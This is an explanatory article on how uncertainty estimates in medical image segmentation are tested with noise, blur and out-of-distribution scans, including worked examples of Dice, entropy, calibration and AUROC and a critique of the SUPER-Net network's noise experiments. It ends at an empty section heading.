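# Out-of-distribution and noise-corrupted inputs as a test of uncertainty estimates in medical image segmentation

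## What segmentation uncertainty is and why it is tested on degraded images

Medical image segmentation divides a scan into labelled regions, such as a tumour, an organ or the background. Doctors use the outlines of these regions to plan radiotherapy and surgery and to measure how fast a tumour grows. Neural networks now draw many of these outlines. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the usual network as returning a single outline per scan. A wrong outline looks just as crisp as a correct one.

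Segmentation uncertainty is an additional network output that gives each point of the scan a number, which should be high where the outline is unreliable so that a clinician can look there first. Researchers test it by deliberately adding noise or blur to images, or by running the network on scans unlike the ones it learned from. They then check whether the uncertainty rises and whether it does so where the outline is wrong, since it can rise elsewhere instead.

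### What the network computes

A scan is a grid of brightness values. Each cell of a three-dimensional scan is called a voxel, like a pixel in a photograph. Much of this research relies on BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour scans, where each MRI scan has 240 × 240 × 155 voxels, or close to nine million.

For each voxel, the network computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. With two classes, tumour and background, a single number p is enough, because if tumour gets p, background gets 1 − p. Each voxel is given the label of the class with the largest number, and the labels of all the voxels form the segmentation mask.

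To grade a mask, researchers compare it with a reference mask, usually an expert's. The standard grade is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both masks) / (voxels in the predicted mask + voxels in the reference mask)

If the network and the expert each mark 100 voxels as tumour and 80 of them coincide, Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.8. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Dice excludes voxels that both masks leave as background. This is an advantage over plain accuracy, because a network that misses a tumour filling 1% of the scan still labels 99% of the voxels correctly.

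Dice requires a reference mask, which is not available in the clinic, so uncertainty estimates are supposed to indicate how far a segmentation can be trusted without one. A p of 0.55 looks less sure than a p of 0.99, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a network that outputs 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation* that these values rarely match true probabilities in modern networks. The usual network also treats each voxel as independent of its neighbours given the image, so its outputs cannot represent the possibility that the whole outline is two millimetres too far to the left.

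### Why clinical scans differ from training scans

Annotated scans are scarce, so a network often learns from few patients and few hospitals. In *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019) trained a network to outline the prostate on MRI scans of 16 patients from one institution, all taken with a phased-array coil, a receiver that sits outside the body. They then ran it on scans from other institutions, some of which were taken with an endorectal coil, a receiver placed in the rectum, next to the prostate. A radiologist would recognise the prostate in either kind of image, but most of the scans that the network segmented badly were endorectal ones.

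Many other things change between the training set and the clinic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, list poor image quality, the uneven appearance of diseased tissue, differing imaging protocols and large variation between patients. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, adds that patient motion during the scan, sensor noise, low resolution and altered contrast may all change a network's behaviour without an obvious warning. The network can then fail silently, which means that it produces a wrong segmentation with high confidence.

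The change of coil is a natural shift, a real difference between training and test scans. Noise or blur that a researcher adds to a test image at a chosen severity is a corruption. Either can make a scan out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the training scans in a way they did not cover, but neither always does. For example, if some of the training scans were blurry, adding a little blur to a test scan does not make it OOD.

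### Several predictions for one voxel

A single run of a network gives one p per voxel. Three methods for getting several are in wide use.

Monte Carlo dropout alters the network a little on each run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at every step, which discourages the network from depending on any few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same scan goes through the network 20 or 30 times with different units missing, which produces 20 or 30 slightly different values of p at every voxel. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026), a study of blood vessels in photographs of the retina, used 30 runs and a dropout probability of 0.3. A network with dropout needs no retraining to use this method. Valiuddin and colleagues collect critics' objections, including that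 the spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate and the size of the network, both of which the researcher picks, rather than on the data.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, from different random starting points. Each network gives its own p. Training should lead the networks to similar answers on familiar images, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Because they have the same training data and design, they can also make the same mistake. Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation. Mehrtash and colleagues trained 100 copies of each network and averaged up to 50 of them, though five were enough for a large part of the improvement.

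Some researchers count votes instead of averaging probabilities. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a study of anatomical segmentation on CT and MRI, computes the share of five networks that did not choose the most common label at a voxel. If three of the five choose liver, the value is 0.4, regardless of how confident each network was.

Test-time augmentation alters the image and leaves the network unchanged. Wang and colleagues apply a random transformation and random noise to the scan, run the network, reverse the transformation on the result so that it lines up with the original, and repeat with a new transformation and new noise. Maganti used six fixed copies of each photograph: the original, two mirror images and three rotations. Rotating a photograph does not turn a blood vessel into background, so if the prediction at a pixel changes, it was fragile.

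### One voxel, three predictions

Entropy measures how open an outcome is. For two classes, in bits, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which gives 1 bit at p = 0.5, a coin toss, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Suppose a voxel has T predictions p₁ to p_T with mean p̄. Then

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_T)] / T

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty at the voxel. The bracketed average is the uncertainty that the predictions have individually. Mutual information is whatever remains after subtracting it, and it measures how far the predictions disagree. Here are three voxels with three predictions each for the class "tumour":

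| Predictions | Mean | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy of single predictions (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for a voxel with predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 as for one with predictions of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, because the mean is 0.5 in both. Mutual information distinguishes them because it measures disagreement between predictions. It is zero for the first voxel, where the predictions are uncertain but identical, and positive for the second, where two predictions strongly favor opposite answers. Variance, another common measure of disagreement, also distinguishes them, with a value of 0 for the first voxel and 0.16 for the second.

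The voxel with three predictions of 0.95 has low entropy and zero mutual information. Both values would be the same if the voxel were healthy tissue, because the formulas don't use the reference label. Every measure in this family describes only the predictions and their spread, so none can detect a mistake that all the predictions share.

Many authors interpret the two parts of the sum as measures of different kinds of uncertainty. They take the average entropy of the single predictions to measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the image and would remain however much training data was added. They take mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not learned and which more data could reduce. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) tested this interpretation, first on an artificial dataset of spheres and cubes.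 Blurred borders and three simulated annotators supplied ambiguity, while changes of colour, shape and position made some inputs unfamiliar. The measures largely separated the two kinds of uncertainty on this dataset. They did not do so on real CT scans of lung nodules, each annotated by four people, where measures of epistemic uncertainty often picked up the ambiguity among annotators as well.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation measures. Wang and colleagues introduced it to medical segmentation as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues found that the mutual information among augmented copies behaved much like that of an ensemble, and concluded that the method suits epistemic uncertainty better. Valiuddin and colleagues regard the separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as mostly theoretical and very hard to achieve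 in practice.

Noise is a textbook source of aleatoric uncertainty, but a network that never trained on noisy scans also lacks knowledge about them, which is epistemic uncertainty. The theory therefore does not clearly predict which of the two should rise when noise is added, so a reported rise in one of them does not confirm the theory.

### What a high value might signal

Researchers hope to use high uncertainty on a scan as a sign of at least four things: a degraded image, an unfamiliar image, a wrong prediction, or a boundary on which experts would disagree. These are distinct, though they often occur together.

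A model's segmentation can stay accurate when the image is degraded. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), added noise and altered brightness barely changed the Dice score on 271 brain scans, and even severe blur lowered it only slightly. High uncertainty on such a scan correctly reflects the poor image quality but wrongly suggests that the predicted outline is inaccurate.

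An image can be unfamiliar to a network without being degraded. Kahl and colleagues trained networks on benign lung nodules and tested them on malignant ones from the same collection, with no added noise or blur.

A prediction can be wrong even on a clean scan of a familiar kind. Jungo and Reyes (2019), in *Assessing Reliability and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Medical Image Segmentation*, trained on 100 BraTS patients and tested on 160 others from the same collection. Their best method reached a mean Dice of 0.879, a respectable score that still leaves many wrong voxels that neither noise nor a new scanner can explain.

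Radiologists may also draw different but equally defensible borders around the same tumour, particularly where it has little contrast with the tissue next to it. High uncertainty along such an edge is appropriate, but asking another expert will not settle where the edge lies. This disagreement also makes a wrong prediction harder to define, since the same outline may match one expert's mask but not another's.

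### Scoring something that has no reference value

An expert can outline a tumour but cannot specify the correct uncertainty for each voxel. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) notes that reference values for uncertainty are unavailable or hard to obtain in real medical settings. Scans with several annotators are a partial exception, because researchers can compare the uncertainty map with the places where the annotators differ. Without such scans, studies rely on proxy measures. These are not interchangeable, and *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) criticises studies for often evaluating proxies such as calibration or OOD detection when their stated purpose is to detect failures.

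The simplest proxy test checks whether uncertainty rises with the severity of the corruption. The researcher adds increasing amounts of noise and plots the average uncertainty at each level. This is convenient because it requires no reference mask, but without one the test can't check whether uncertainty is high where the segmentation is wrong. A uniform rise across the whole scan would produce a good curve without showing the clinician where to look.

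Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. Of 100 voxels that a network labels as cancer with confidence 0.7, about 70 should be cancer. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the voxels into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all voxels in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A perfect ECE is 0. The ECE weights each bin by its number of voxels, so easy background can hide a serious problem. If 100 voxels at the edge of a tumour have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, and confidence matches accuracy on 900 background voxels, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With a larger field of view that includes 9,900 such background voxels, the ECE drops to 0.003, even though the tumour edge is just as poorly calibrated.

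Error ranking tests only whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than correct ones. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. With two failed scans and three good ones, there are six pairs of a failure and a success. If the failure has the higher uncertainty in five of them, the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The same calculation works for single voxels. It also works for OOD detection, with unfamiliar scans in place of failures and familiar scans in place of successes. An AUROC of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two groups were compared, since a score that perfectly separates noisy scans from clean ones may be useless for separating good outlines from bad ones.

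A method can also improve calibration without improving the ranking of voxels by uncertainty. Temperature scaling, the standard way to improve calibration, divides all of a network's raw scores by one constant. This can bring every confidence closer to the actual accuracy, but it doesn't change the order of the voxels in a single two-class prediction, so it cannot help pick out the errors. Maganti found that it did not improve the selection of pixels for review. The choice of sampling method mattered far more. Test-time augmentation reached an AUROC of 0.881 for detecting wrong pixels, against 0.722 for Monte Carlo dropout. On retinal photographs from two other collections, the AUROC stayed above 0.83 while Dice fell by 6.5 points, so the ranking held up reasonably well under this natural shift even as the masks got worse.

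Deferral means handing a scan or a pixel to a human because its uncertainty is high. The share that the network keeps is the coverage, and the average error on that share is the risk. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk as coverage increases from a few of the most certain cases to all of them. Consider four scans with Dice scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and take the error to be 1 − Dice. At full coverage the risk is 0.25. If the scan with Dice 0.4 has the highest uncertainty, deferring it lowers the risk to 0.13 at 75% coverage. If one of the 0.9 scans has the highest uncertainty, deferring it raises the risk to 0.3 and uses an expert's time on a scan the network segmented well. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, where lower is better. It depends on the quality of both the masks and the uncertainty ranking, so Kahl and colleagues also report a version that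 corrects for the masks.

Maganti's best combination deferred 25% of the pixels and cut the error rate on the rest by about 80%. Kahl and colleagues doubt that deferring individual pixels has a plausible use, since hospitals want to find faulty scans. Giving each scan a single score requires condensing its whole uncertainty map, a step called aggregation.

Studies also define failure differently. *IMPACT-Seg* counts a structure as failed when its Dice is below 0.7, and repeats the analysis with a limit of 0.5. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) sets the limit at 0.82 for the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, and adds a limit of 2.5 mm on the distance between the two outlines after discarding the most extreme 5% of boundary points. A segmentation with a Dice of 0.75 would therefore count as a failure only in the second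 study. Each limit may be sensible for its own purpose, but the two studies' AUROCs are not directly comparable.

Results on one dataset also cannot safely be assumed to hold on another. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) evaluated OOD detection, failure detection and calibration as separate tasks on driving scenes. The benefit of repeated predictions over a single run varied strongly with the dataset and the network design, and a single run was adequate for some tasks.

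### Calibrated over the dataset, miscalibrated for the patient

In 2019, Jungo and Reyes gave an early demonstration that a reassuring score can be misleading. They compared a plain network's entropy with Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, a network that predicts its own noise level, and auxiliary networks trained to predict segmentation errors. They tested these methods on brain tumour images from BraTS and skin lesion photographs from the ISIC dataset.

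The methods were rather well calibrated over all the voxels of a dataset, but poorly calibrated for more than half of the individual cases in both datasets. On the brain scans, the networks were underconfident for about 28% of patients, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied, and overconfident for about 32%. On the skin images, they were underconfident for 46% of cases and overconfident for 18%.

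If a network has an average confidence of 0.8 on each of two patients, and it is right on 95% of the voxels of one and 65% of the other, it is right on 80% overall and the pooled calibration looks perfect. But a doctor treating one of those patients would be relying on confidence that is too low for the first or too high for the second. The methods also tended to err in the same direction on the same patient, so replacing one with another would have helped little.

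Jungo and Reyes also used a measure that the background doesn't distort: the overlap, computed like Dice, between the voxels with high uncertainty and the voxels where the mask was wrong. On the brain scans, the plain network scored 0.43. The network that predicts its own noise level scored 0.05, so its uncertainty was almost entirely in the wrong places. Yet its calibration error (ECE) was 1.1%, hardly worse than the plain network's 0.9%, so the two would seem about equally good judged by ECE alone.

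Jungo and Reyes concluded that voxel uncertainty, condensed into a score per patient, was not reliable enough to detect failed segmentations. Mehrtash and colleagues were more optimistic. Using ensembles of 50 networks, they averaged the entropy over the predicted structure only and found correlations with a transformed Dice score of between 0.77 and 0.92 in absolute value, with a few outliers. This average correctly flagged cases that included the prostate scans from the endorectal coil. The test scans may explain part of the difference. A strong correlation is easier to get when some of the masks are very poor, and the prostate test included scans of a kind on which the network plainly failed. Jungo and Reyes applied no corruption or deliberate shift, so their uncertainty scores had to separate fair masks from good ones. The two findings are compatible, because uncertainty may detect severe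 failures and still be a poor guide to segmentation quality among ordinary patients.

### Where the test comes from

Researchers began testing uncertainty on progressively damaged medical scans after the method was used in image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) set the pattern with a large comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They argued that uncertainty matters most when the data shift away from the training set, and that good behaviour on familiar data is little evidence of good behaviour after such a shift.

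Their datasets included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each, which gave 80 versions of every test set. They could still measure accuracy because the labels remained correct; a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. They also gave the CIFAR-10 classifiers pictures of house numbers, for which none of the available labels is right. Accuracy is meaningless for these pictures, so one can only check whether the entropy goes up.

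Ovadia and colleagues hoped that predictions would become more uncertain as the distortion increases, *assuming that the distortion lowers accuracy*. That condition is important but easy to overlook. If a network handles mild blur without losing accuracy, its confidence should stay the same, and a test that rewards any rise in uncertainty would wrongly give it a lower score.

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse as the shift increased, whatever the method. Good calibration on clean test images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Temperature scaling, for example, was well calibrated on clean images but became much less so as the distortion grew. Ensembles performed best under shift on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, most methods gave confident answers even for images from a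 different dataset that contained no digits. *Improved post-hoc probability calibration for out-of-domain MRI segmentation* (2022) says that, for scans too, most calibration methods do poorly on OOD images, where calibration is most desirable.

Corruptions are practical for testing in medicine because noise does not move a tumour. The expert's mask for the clean scan still applies to the noisy one, so researchers can generate many test sets from a single annotated collection, whereas a natural shift requires new scans and new annotations. Segmentation is harder to evaluate this way than classification because the network makes millions of predictions per image instead of one. Its average uncertainty can rise because the background has become noisy, even while its confidence in a wrong prediction at the tumour's edge stays at 0.95. Severe blur can also erase the edge from the image, in which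 case the network is scored against an outline that no radiologist could draw from the same image.

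## Gaussian noise and a network that computes its own variance: SUPER-Net

SUPER-Net is a segmentation network that produces a mask and an uncertainty map in the same run. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles estimate uncertainty by comparing many predictions, while SUPER-Net makes a single prediction and uses formulas to carry a variance through every layer. Its developers tested the network, whose current version dates from October 2025, on scans with Gaussian noise, adding a random number from a bell-shaped distribution to each pixel. Because the formulas are explicit, one can work out some of the noise's effect on the variance by hand.

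### How a variance passes through the network

An ordinary network stores one number for each weight, the factor by which it multiplies an input. SUPER-Net stores a mean and a variance, which describe a Gaussian distribution over the weight's possible values. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Many slightly different values of a weight usually fit the training data about equally well, and the variance is meant to measure how widely those values spread.

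One way to use such weights is to draw a value for each, run the network, and repeat this many times to see how the output varies. SUPER-Net instead uses formulas that approximate the mean and variance a very large number of draws would give.

The first step is a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every brightness value in the patch underneath by the matching weight and adds up the results. Write the patch as a list of numbers x and the kernel as a list w, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ (the variances of the weights, plus how they vary together). The score z = w·x then has

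mean of z = m·x

variance of z = xᵀΣx

These two formulas are exact. If the weights are independent and all have variance s², the covariance matrix is s²I and the second formula becomes s²‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared brightness values.

If every pixel in a 3×3 patch has brightness 0.5, and a kernel's nine weights each have mean 0.2 and variance 0.04, the mean score is 9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The squared brightnesses sum to 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the variance of the score is 0.04 × 2.25 = 0.09.

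The score next goes through an activation function, most often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. No simple exact rule gives the output mean and variance for every such function, so SUPER-Net uses a Taylor approximation. In its simplest form, this replaces the function f with its tangent line at the input mean μ. The output then has mean f(μ) and variance f′(μ)² times the input variance. ReLU has slope 1 above zero and 0 below, so the variance either stays the same or becomes zero. This approximation is crude when the mean is near zero. A Gaussian score with mean 0 and variance 1 has a variance of about 0.34 after ReLU, but the approximation gives 1 if the mean is slightly positive and 0 if it is slightly negative.

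In the example the mean is 0.9, so ReLU changes nothing. From here on the inputs to each layer are uncertain as well as the weights. When a weight with mean m and variance s² multiplies an independent input with mean μ and variance v, the product has

variance = m²v + s²μ² + s²v

The first term is uncertainty from the layers below, the second is uncertainty added by this layer's weight, and the third comes from the two together. With m = 2 and s² = 0.1, the mean becomes 1.8 and the variance 0.36 + 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.45.

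The last step is softmax. With two classes, only the difference between the tumour score and the background score matters, and the slope of the function is p(1 − p). So

variance of p ≈ [p(1 − p)]² × variance of the score difference

If the difference is 1.8 and its variance is 0.45, the pixel's tumour probability is 0.86, with a variance of about 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A real network does the same arithmetic for every pixel, with many layers and far more weights. Each layer computes two quantities, so a single pass takes more computation than in a plain network, but it doesn't have to be repeated 20 or 30 times.

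SUPER-Net learns the means and the variances together during training. A common loss for networks that output a mean μ and a variance v for a target y is

(y − μ)² / v + log v

The first term penalises a small variance where the prediction is far off, and the second penalises a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is lowest when v equals the squared error, so training pushes the variance up where predictions tend to be wrong. Training does not directly correct the spread of Monte Carlo dropout in this way. There is therefore good reason to hope that a learned variance will track errors, although training on clean scans only fits it to the errors that clean scans produce.

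The map also omits how the uncertainties of different pixels are correlated. It shows only the diagonal of the prediction's covariance matrix, one variance per pixel. Like a plain network's probabilities, it therefore cannot capture uncertainty about a shift of the whole outline. The complete matrix would include these correlations, but for a single BraTS slice of 240 × 240 pixels it would have about 3.3 billion entries.

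### Masks under noise

The developers tested SUPER-Net on lung CT scans and on MRI scans of the hippocampus and brain tumours. They compared it with a plain U-Net (the standard design for medical segmentation), Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of five networks.

They gave the noise level in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for the ratio of signal to noise, so lower numbers mean noisier images. On the usual definition, 14 dB means the image has about 25 times the power of the noise, and a typical noise value is about a fifth of a typical brightness value. At 3 dB, the image has only about twice the power of the noise, and a typical noise value is about 70% of a typical brightness value.

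| Lung CT scans | Dice, SUPER-Net | Dice, the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Noise on lung pixels only, about 14 dB | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Noise on the whole image, about 3 dB | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The four networks performed about equally well on clean scans. With moderate noise on the lungs, SUPER-Net's score fell by 0.04, while the others' fell by 0.18 to 0.20. SUPER-Net still came first with heavy noise everywhere, but this hardly matters because none of the outlines were clinically usable. SUPER-Net also kept more of its accuracy than the other networks under adversarial attacks, which make small changes to the image designed to cause errors.

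These mask results suggest that SUPER-Net is a more robust segmentation network, but a network can have a robust mask and a useless uncertainty map, or the reverse. A network can also become robust without computing a variance. Noise with standard deviation τ shifts a first-layer score by a random amount of typical size τ‖m‖, so any training that keeps the mean weights small will make a network less sensitive to noise. Bayesian training usually includes a penalty that does this. Adding noise to the training images often helps too, and a U-Net trained that way would be a hard baseline to beat.

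Restricting the noise to the lung pixels requires the reference mask, so the noise stops exactly at the correct outline, which noise from a real scanner does not do. This also makes the uncertainty map harder to interpret. If the map were high only because the image was noisy, it would still be high over the lungs, where most of the newly missed pixels would be, and so would appear to mark the errors.

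### Variance on correct and wrong pixels

The most direct evidence that SUPER-Net's variance is higher where the network makes errors comes from brain tumour scans without added noise, so noise cannot explain the difference. The variance was 0.007 to 0.008 on correctly labelled pixels and 0.289 to 0.336 on wrongly labelled ones, roughly 40 times as high.

The value 0.289 cannot be the true variance of one class probability, because a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. It may be a sum over several classes or a rescaled value. It may also come from the straight-line approximation, which can exceed the limit. At p = 0.5, the softmax formula multiplies the score variance by 0.0625, so a score variance of 5 gives 0.31. The values may still rank pixels usefully, but using them as variances of probabilities in further calculations requires care.

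The variance that SUPER-Net learns may account for little of the gap. Most correct pixels lie well inside the tumour or far out in the background, where p is close to 0 or 1, while many wrong pixels lie near an edge, where p is closer to 0.5. The softmax formula alone separates these groups. If the score variance were 1 everywhere, a pixel with p = 0.99 would get an output variance of about 0.0001, and a pixel with p = 0.5 would get 0.0625, over 600 times as much. A plain U-Net already outputs p, so its entropy would also be low on the first pixel and high on the second. A more informative test would therefore compare how well SUPER-Net's variance and the plain network's entropy separate wrong pixels from right ones on the same scans.

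A difference in averages can also hide silent failures. If six wrong pixels have a variance of 0.5 and four have a variance of 0.005, their average is 0.302, which is in the range reported for SUPER-Net. But those four errors have a variance as low as a typical correct pixel's. An AUROC would reveal this overlap.

The developers also tried removing the most uncertain pixels and scoring the rest. If the network is most uncertain where it is wrong, the score should improve. Suppose two masks of 100 pixels each share 80, for a Dice of 0.8. The 30 most uncertain pixels are then removed, made up of 10 that the network wrongly marked as tumour, 10 tumour pixels that it missed and 10 tumour pixels that it got right. The masks now have 80 pixels each and share 70, so Dice rises to 0.875. The test is sensible, but the developers report it for only one scan, which cannot show how often it works. It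 also needs a baseline, because errors in a reasonable mask gather along the edge, and removing a thin band of pixels around every outline would tend to raise Dice without any uncertainty estimate.

The paper's remaining evidence is a set of curves in which SUPER-Net's average variance rises steadily as the noise increases. It has no such curves for the ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, whose disagreement might have risen just as steadily on the same scans, so the curves give no reason to prefer SUPER-Net's uncertainty to the alternatives. A steady rise is also less impressive than it appears, as the convolution formula shows.

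### Why noise raises the variance in the first layer

The following analysis is independent of SUPER-Net's developers and uses only the formula for the first convolution. With kernel covariance s²I, the variance of a first-layer score is s²‖x‖². Now add noise to the patch, independently at each of its n pixels, with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The expected sum of squares becomes ‖x‖² + nτ², so

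expected variance = s²(‖x‖² + nτ²)

The noise adds s²nτ² on average. The formula contains neither the mask nor the reference label, so the increase is the same whether or not the network labels the pixel correctly. The assumption of equal, independent variances simplifies the algebra but is not essential. For any covariance matrix Σ, the noise adds τ² times the sum of the weight variances, which is positive unless every weight has zero variance.

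For the 3×3 patch of 0.5s, ‖x‖² is 2.25. Noise with standard deviation 0.5 adds 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the expected variance doubles. With the kernel from the earlier example, it rises from 0.09 to 0.18, while the mean score is still 0.9 on average. After the same second layer, the variance is about 0.82 instead of 0.45, and after softmax it is about 0.012 instead of 0.007. The probability of tumour is still 0.86, so if the pixel is tumour, the label is still correct, but the uncertainty is about 80% higher.

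The variance on a single patch can also fall, since the noise may happen to darken the patch. These chance effects nearly cancel when averaged over the tens of thousands of patches in an image. We would expect the first layer to produce a smooth upward curve of average variance even if the network had no information about its errors.

According to the formula, noise multiplies the average first-layer variance by 1 plus the ratio of noise power to signal power. At the noise levels in the lung tests, this is an increase of 4% at 14 dB, 50% at 3 dB, and 100% at 0 dB, the level in the example above. The first layer alone therefore adds little variance under moderate noise but a good deal under heavy noise. The increase also varies widely within an image. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the variance by 4% on a patch where every pixel is 0.5, but doubles it on a darker patch where every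 pixel is 0.1. The lungs are among the dark regions of a CT scan with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 because they are full of air.

The same formula implies that blurring an image lowers the first-layer variance, even though blur removes the detail needed to place an edge. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which lowers the sum of squares wherever the brightness varies. For example, a patch with five pixels of brightness 1 and four of brightness 0 has ‖x‖² = 5. Smoothing it until every pixel is 5/9 reduces ‖x‖² to about 2.8, so the variance drops by almost half. Making the whole image brighter raises the variance without removing any information. The first-layer variance therefore depends on the image's energy, ‖x‖², which noise happens to increase.

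### What happens after the first layer

Later layers can weaken this effect or even reverse it. ReLU discards the variance of every score whose mean is negative, so the extra variance in those scores doesn't reach later layers. Learned kernels often average over neighbouring positions, which reduces independent noise in the means. Training also sets the weight variances, and if those in the first layer are small, s²nτ² is small too and most of the output variance comes from elsewhere.

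Softmax can reduce the variance the most. Suppose that noise doubles the variance of a score difference from 1 to 2 but also pushes p from 0.8 to 0.95. The output variance falls by more than 80%, from 0.16² × 1 = 0.026 to 0.0475² × 2 = 0.0045. If the noise pushed the pixel towards the wrong class, the result is a silent failure despite the additional variance in the first layer.

The effect can also repeat across layers, because each layer adds variance in proportion to the squared size of its inputs. If noise makes the activations larger, the second term in the product formula grows at every layer the noise reaches. Algebra alone can't determine which of these tendencies dominates in a trained network, but it does show that average variance can rise for reasons that don't involve errors. The curves are therefore weak evidence of error detection. A network trained with a loss that favors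 higher uncertainty at higher noise levels would produce such curves more or less by construction.

### A control for the noise level

Comparing pixels at the same noise level shows whether the variance tracks errors or only noise. For scans at each level, the AUROC measures how well the variance separates misclassified pixels from correct ones. If the variance depends only on the noise level, it will be about the same in both groups and the AUROC will be near 0.5. If the AUROC is clearly above 0.5 at every level, the variance carries information about errors that the noise level does not.

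Pooling pixels from different noise levels can inflate the AUROC. Suppose 100 pixels come from lightly noisy scans and 10 of them are misclassified, while another 100 come from heavily noisy scans and 50 of them are misclassified. Every pixel in the first group has an uncertainty of 1 and every pixel in the second has an uncertainty of 2, so the uncertainty cannot distinguish pixels at the same noise level. Counting ties as half, the pooled AUROC is a respectable-looking 0.74, even though the AUROC within each group is 0.5.

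A second, easier control is to rescale the image after adding noise so that its average squared brightness is the same as before. This cancels the average first-layer increase under the simple model but leaves the noise in place. If the curves go flat, they were mostly measuring energy. Rescaling also lowers the contrast of the anatomy, so one would want to check how it affects the mask. Another option is to add noise only in a distant part of the background where the mask stays correct. Any rise in variance there is a false alarm for a clinician looking for errors.

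In the lung results, SUPER-Net's Dice fell only from 0.83 to 0.79 at 14 dB, so its uncertainty about the outline should have risen only a little. At 3 dB Dice fell to 0.21, and the uncertainty should have risen a great deal. A plot of variance against Dice, with the noise levels marked, would help to show whether the uncertainty changed in this way.

### A broader comparison by the same group

In *Testing the Trust* (July 2026), Carannante, Bouaynaya and colleagues, the group behind SUPER-Net, argue that most earlier evaluations of Bayesian segmentation rely on clean test images, with little testing on degraded ones, and do not examine whether predicted uncertainty correlates meaningfully with segmentation quality. The criticism is fair, and its second part also applies to the curves of average variance in the SUPER-Net tests.

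The study compares deterministic networks, which give one fixed prediction, with Bayesian ones on several datasets and types of corruption. It measures segmentation quality with Dice and the same kind of trimmed distance between outlines as the hippocampus study. It also measures the predictive variance and how it relates to whether the segmentation is correct.

Carannante and colleagues look separately at over-segmentation, where the mask is too large, and under-segmentation, where it is too small. This is useful because both errors can give the same Dice score. If a tumour covers 100 voxels, a mask that covers 50 of them and nothing else has a Dice of 2 × 50 / 150 = 0.67. A mask that covers all 100 along with 100 voxels of healthy tissue has a Dice of 2 × 100 / 300, also 0.67. In radiotherapy, the first mask could leave half the tumour without its full dose, and the second could irradiate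 as much healthy tissue as tumour. An uncertainty map that flags only one kind of error would have quite different uses depending on which kind it flags.

The networks behaved similarly on clean or mildly corrupted images and diverged as the corruption grew. This matches the lung CT results, where all four methods had the same Dice without noise. Networks that learn and propagate uncertainty during training tended to hold up better under severe corruption and to produce uncertainty that correlated better with segmentation errors. Carannante and colleagues conclude only that this tendency suggests potential advantages for safety-critical use.

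SUPER-Net belongs to the family of networks that did best, so the researchers were testing their own type of method. This is common in the field and doesn't suggest bad faith, but it is a reason to trust the results somewhat less. Researchers who run such a comparison choose the corruptions, their severities, and the settings of the rival methods, such as the dropout rate, and they usually know best how to tune their own method. A comparison by a group with no stake in the outcome would be stronger evidence.

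The correlation with errors is still the most relevant of these findings because it concerns the uncertainty and not just the mask. Its strength as evidence again depends on the noise level. Severe corruption makes the mask worse and, through the first layer, can raise the variance of a network that propagates it. Pooling mild and severe images will then make variance correlate with errors, even if it doesn't distinguish good masks from bad ones at the same severity. This would most favor networks that propagate variance from the first layer onwards, because the input directly affects their variance.

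## Three uncertainty methods under blur, rotation, blanked regions and a change from CT to MRI

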